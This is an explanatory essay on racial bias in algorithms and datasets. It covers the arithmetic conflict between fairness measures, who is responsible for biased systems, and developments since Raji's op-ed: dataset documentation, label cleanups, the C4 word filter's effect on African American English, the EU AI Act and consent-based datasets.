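Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 80 percent of a program's high-risk labels are correct (a PPV of 0.8) and it labels 60 percent of the people who reoffend high risk (a TPR of 0.6). In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the program labels 300 of them high risk. Since 80 percent of its high-risk labels are correct, it labels 375 people high risk in all, including 75 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 15 percent. In the second group, 200 people reoffend, and the program labels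 120 of them high risk. It labels 150 people high risk in all, including 30 of the 800 who don't reoffend, or 3.75 percent. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to get one in the group with the higher base rate.

If the program lowered that group's false positive rate to 3.75 percent at the same PPV, it would flag only 15 percent of the group's reoffenders, compared with 60 percent in the other group. No program can equalize all three measures while the base rates differ, unless it produces no false positives.

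Better labels may change the numbers that go into the equation, but the equation still holds. Developers usually calculate p from arrests, so if heavier policing inflates p for Black defendants, the records cause some of the conflict. If p really does differ between groups, perhaps because of past discrimination, the conflict remains and somebody has to choose which errors to equalize.

### Who is responsible?

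Raji's claim that builders are responsible depends on choices like these. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm. The manufacturer of the hospital software could change the label, and began working on a change after outsiders showed the label's effects.

But the algorithm's developers had reasons to choose cost. Part of the hospital program's purpose was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and nonprofit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. An engineer who proposed predicting illness would have had to defend a model that scored worse on the industry's test. The hospital decided how to use the scores, and its doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they made little difference to the share of Black patients.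 Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

Responsibility should follow the power to change a system, and one engineer may have very little. At Clarifai, Raji was an intern who could not insist on better pictures, and it would be unfair to hold her as responsible as the people who could have paid for them. Most of the responsibility falls on companies and those who run them, and some on clients who could refuse to buy. A police department that supplies tainted records is also more responsible than the programmer who receives them. Raji's criticism of LeCun fits this view, since she stressed that he led an industry lab.

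Builders' responsibility also depends on what they know. Nautilus says they may lack "insidious intent" but can't claim ignorance, because people who work with large datasets know that detailed records contain traces of race. That is a fair charge against a developer who deletes the race column and assumes that is enough. It is harsher on the makers of the hospital software, whose cost predictions looked fair to both groups by a standard test. Since 2019, developers who use cost as a measure of need have had much less excuse.

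Builders can also decline to build. In an article on grading algorithms, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Raji complained that people treat even well-supported objections as a call for small fixes instead of asking whether the system is fit for its purpose. Kusner and Loftus similarly think a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems in place. An engineer can rarely decide alone not to build a system, but a company or a city can.

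### White supremacy without intent

If "white supremacy" implies intent, the phrase is unfair to the makers of the hospital software, because Obermeyer and colleagues describe its bias as inadvertent.

Scholars use "structural racism" to describe how a society is arranged, whatever the motives of the people in it. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) refers to "institutionalised white supremacy", which persists as discrimination takes new forms. It adds that people often accept data practices that support structural racism because they see them as objective or even benevolent. The hospital software fits this description well, since it could put healthier white patients ahead of Black patients without anyone involved disliking Black patients. Sociologists speak of color-blind racism when rules that ignore race preserve racial inequality, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind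 Racism* (2024) applies the idea to algorithms. Prospect makes the same argument about sexism, attributing software that treats nurses as women and doctors as men to centuries of assumptions rather than to a sexist programmer.

This answers the objection about intent, but if the system works without racists, there may be no particular person to blame. People can still be responsible in the sense of having a duty to find and repair the harm, because that duty doesn't depend on motive. A landlord has to fix a dangerous staircase even if she didn't know it was dangerous when she bought the house.

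The structural account is also too broad to guide repairs. Planted evidence in police files and a badly chosen cost label may both sustain white supremacy in this sense, but they need different remedies. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* offers a more practical version, which is to look for the effects of racism instead of the effects of race. In the hospital's case, that means asking what kept Black patients from getting care rather than what is different about them. A developer can act on part of the answer by choosing another label, but only the hospital can make it easier for those patients to see a doctor.

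## How was the op-ed received, and have developers done what it asked?

The op-ed drew little documented response. Since 2020, developers have improved the documentation of many public datasets and removed some offensive labels, but several of the largest companies disclose less about their training data than they once did.

The clearest direct response is the short blog post summarizing Raji's argument, which LATR Lab's *Data Analytics Research* (2020) dates to December 2020. Its writer doesn't dispute anything in the op-ed, and readers left no comments. No published rebuttal has been found. This doesn't show how many people read the op-ed, since most op-ed readers never write about what they read. Raji doesn't include the op-ed among the selected publications on her CV, but the omission means little because that list consists of research papers.

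Other researchers have praised Raji's broader work on data. In *Clean up web datasets*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares unaudited, uncurated web data to toxic waste and names Raji, Gebru and Buolamwini among those at the forefront of cleaning it up. She adds that such work is underfunded and that the field undervalues it. Her praise is good evidence of Raji's standing, but it doesn't show that the op-ed changed anyone's practice.

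### What software professionals think

*The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism*, a survey, gives some idea of how the op-ed's intended audience sees the subject. Besides the 44 percent who favored more diverse datasets, over 20 percent said that software teams need to be more diverse, and almost 7 percent wanted teams trained in diversity and inclusion. One respondent asked for better social science teaching for technology students, and another thought developers should consider racism from the first step of designing an algorithm.

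Three percent believed that algorithms cause no racism. "I don't see racism in algorithms," one respondent wrote. Another comment equates interfering with data to lying. Changing the label in the hospital software didn't require anyone to alter a patient's record, though that complaint would be fair against someone who falsified records to get a result they liked.

The true share of skeptics may be higher than 3 percent, because people who think the subject is nonsense have less reason to answer a survey about it. The respondents were also recommending remedies, which is easier than carrying them out.

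When the op-ed came out, researchers who worried about careless data practices were asking developers to disclose where their data came from, delete harmful labels, and state what each dataset was suitable for. Developers have made uneven progress on these requests.

### Disclosing where data comes from

For years, developers could release a dataset without explaining how they had made it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form, modeled on the datasheets that electronics manufacturers publish to list each component's operating limits. Dataset makers would write down why they built the dataset, how they collected and labeled it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid.

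If an engineer at Clarifai had needed to fill in a form saying where the two sets of pictures came from, they might have noticed that the sets differed in ways other than nudity. But filling in the form wouldn't have required anyone to pay for better pictures.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, encourages uploaders to fill in a "dataset card" along these lines. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analyzed 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of the cards for datasets with no downloads. That is encouraging, since a badly documented dataset does little harm if nobody uses it. But uploaders mostly described the contents and format. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about racial skew would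 go, took up only 2.1 percent of the text.

The companies with the most widely used models have often become less open about their training data. In 2020 OpenAI listed the five text collections it used to train GPT-3 and how heavily it drew on each. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld any description of the training dataset, citing competition and safety. A company that names its sources also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it over copyright.

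*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in December 2025, measured how much leading developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The Allen Institute for AI went further in 2024, when it released a language model, OLMo, together with the text it was trained on, about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

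Public data lets outsiders find faults that they could otherwise only guess at. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and three colleagues compared models trained on 400 million or 2 billion captioned pictures from the LAION collections, which were then public. They gave the models photographs of faces and a list of possible descriptions. Among the larger models, those trained on more data were 65 percent more likely to label a Black man a criminal and 69 percent more likely to label a Latino man one. Among the smaller models, the same increase in data reduced these errors by 20 and 47 percent, respectively. More web data can therefore make a model more or less prejudiced, depending on the model, and nobody could have run this comparison if the developers had kept their data secret.

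The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained them on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these rules on August 2, 2026.

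In the Commission's template, a company lists its main public datasets and the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The summary is a good starting point for an audit, since a researcher could learn from it that a model relied heavily on a particular forum. But the researcher would need other information to find out which posts the company filtered out or how its raters judged different dialects.

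### Deleting harmful labels

The best-known cleanup had begun before Raji's op-ed. In September 2019, the team behind ImageNet announced that it would remove many of the insulting labels for people that Crawford and Paglen had publicized. Graduate students reviewed all 2,832 categories of people (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Fairer Datasets*). They marked a category unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, like a racial slur, or could offend in some contexts, like many terms for religion and sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 unsafe, more than half, and the team set out to remove the roughly 600,000 pictures in them.

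Some harmless words also make bad labels. Nobody can see from a photograph that someone is a philanthropist, so a labeler has to rely on a stereotype of what philanthropists look like. The team therefore had people rate how easy each remaining word was to picture. In the end, the team judged about 94 percent of ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people either potentially offensive or too hard to picture, which left 158.

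The cleanup probably changed few models, because most developers had not trained on these categories. It still set a useful precedent, since the dataset's creators accepted responsibility for the labels.

MIT went further and withdrew an entire dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, after Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported in the summer of 2020 that its labels included racist slurs. Its creators said the pictures, 32 pixels on each side, were too small for people to check reliably by eye.

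Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined about a thousand papers that cited three image datasets. Researchers had used two of the datasets for recognizing people, and the creators of those two withdrew them in 2019. Researchers kept using both, often through modified versions that other people had posted. A developer who deletes a label also needs to track who has the old version of the dataset and tell them why it changed.

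Deleting text causes a different problem. Google built C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, partly by throwing out every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, reconstructed what the filter had removed. They used a statistical tool to estimate which variety of English each page was written in:

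| Variety of English | Share of pages the word filter removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The filter was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in white-aligned English. The dialect labels are estimates based on word choice, so the exact figures are uncertain, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

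The filter also removed a disproportionate number of pages that mention gay and lesbian people. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of these and found that 36 percent of the pages with the word "gay", and 22 percent of those with "lesbian", were neither offensive nor sexual. Only about 31 percent of all the pages the filter removed belonged to groups that were mostly sexual. The rest included medical and legal writing.

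Google's engineers presumably wanted a model that wouldn't write obscenities. But a model that rarely sees African American English in training will probably handle it worse, and it may learn about Black people mostly from what other people write. The word list was quick to apply, but it failed because it required no judgment about any particular page. Developers who want to remove abuse without silencing its targets have to check what they delete as carefully as what they keep, which takes more work than running a word list.

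### Stating what a system is fit for

Raji helped write the standard proposal for documenting finished models, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues. Under the proposal, developers would publish a short document with each model, giving the model's intended uses, the uses it isn't suited to, and its accuracy for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups.

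Their first example was a program that detects smiles, trained on the CelebA pictures of celebrities. The card shows that the people wrongly reported as smiling were disproportionately older men, which a single accuracy score would have hidden. The card also includes a warning that the results do not cover race or skin type, because CelebA has no labels for them. The skin cancer researchers had the same problem, which a model card can disclose but not fix.

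Most large AI companies now publish some version of model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. Developers most often filled in the section on how they trained the model, and much less often the sections on its limitations and how they had tested it. A hospital or police department would most need those last two sections before buying a model.

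The AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those that police, employers and lenders use. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Developers may also process sensitive information such as race, under strict conditions, when they can't find and correct a bias without it. That could help with the gap in the smile detector's card.

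These rules have been slower to take effect than the requirement for training-data summaries. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as policing and hiring, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. It argued that companies needed technical standards first, and those were late. The rules' wording is also open to dispute, since arrest records can be free of errors and still be a poor measure of crime.

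### Why fair datasets are hard to build

In 2025 a team at Sony AI showed that developers can collect pictures of people with much more care than usual. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues describe their dataset, FHIBE, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*. (Alice Xiang had written a 2019 paper with Raji on whether technical definitions of fairness are compatible with the law.) FHIBE has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They all consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They also reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces.

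The researchers have already used FHIBE, a test set, to find faults in models. They asked one vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, what crime the person in a photograph had committed, though the photographs contained no evidence of any crime. The model gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

ImageNet has more than 14 million pictures, well over a thousand times as many as Sony's dataset, because its creators took them from the web without asking anyone. A developer could test a model on pictures collected with consent, like Sony's, but training a large model only on such pictures would require far more of them than anybody has collected.

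For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, several of them also at Sony AI, interviewed 30 people who build datasets. They distinguish between fairness in what a dataset contains, in how its makers treat contributors, and in how they release it. These goals can conflict. If a team with a fixed budget doubles what it pays each contributor, it can afford only half as many, which makes it harder to include small groups. Detailed information about each person's background helps others test for bias but makes that person easier to identify.

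Some obstacles are outside a curator's control. The interviewees had to work within their organizations' budgets and privacy laws that differ between countries, and their research field gives more credit for new models than for careful data. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) had found the same preference in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Ninety-two percent of them had experienced neglected data problems causing trouble later at least once, often long after anyone could easily fix them.
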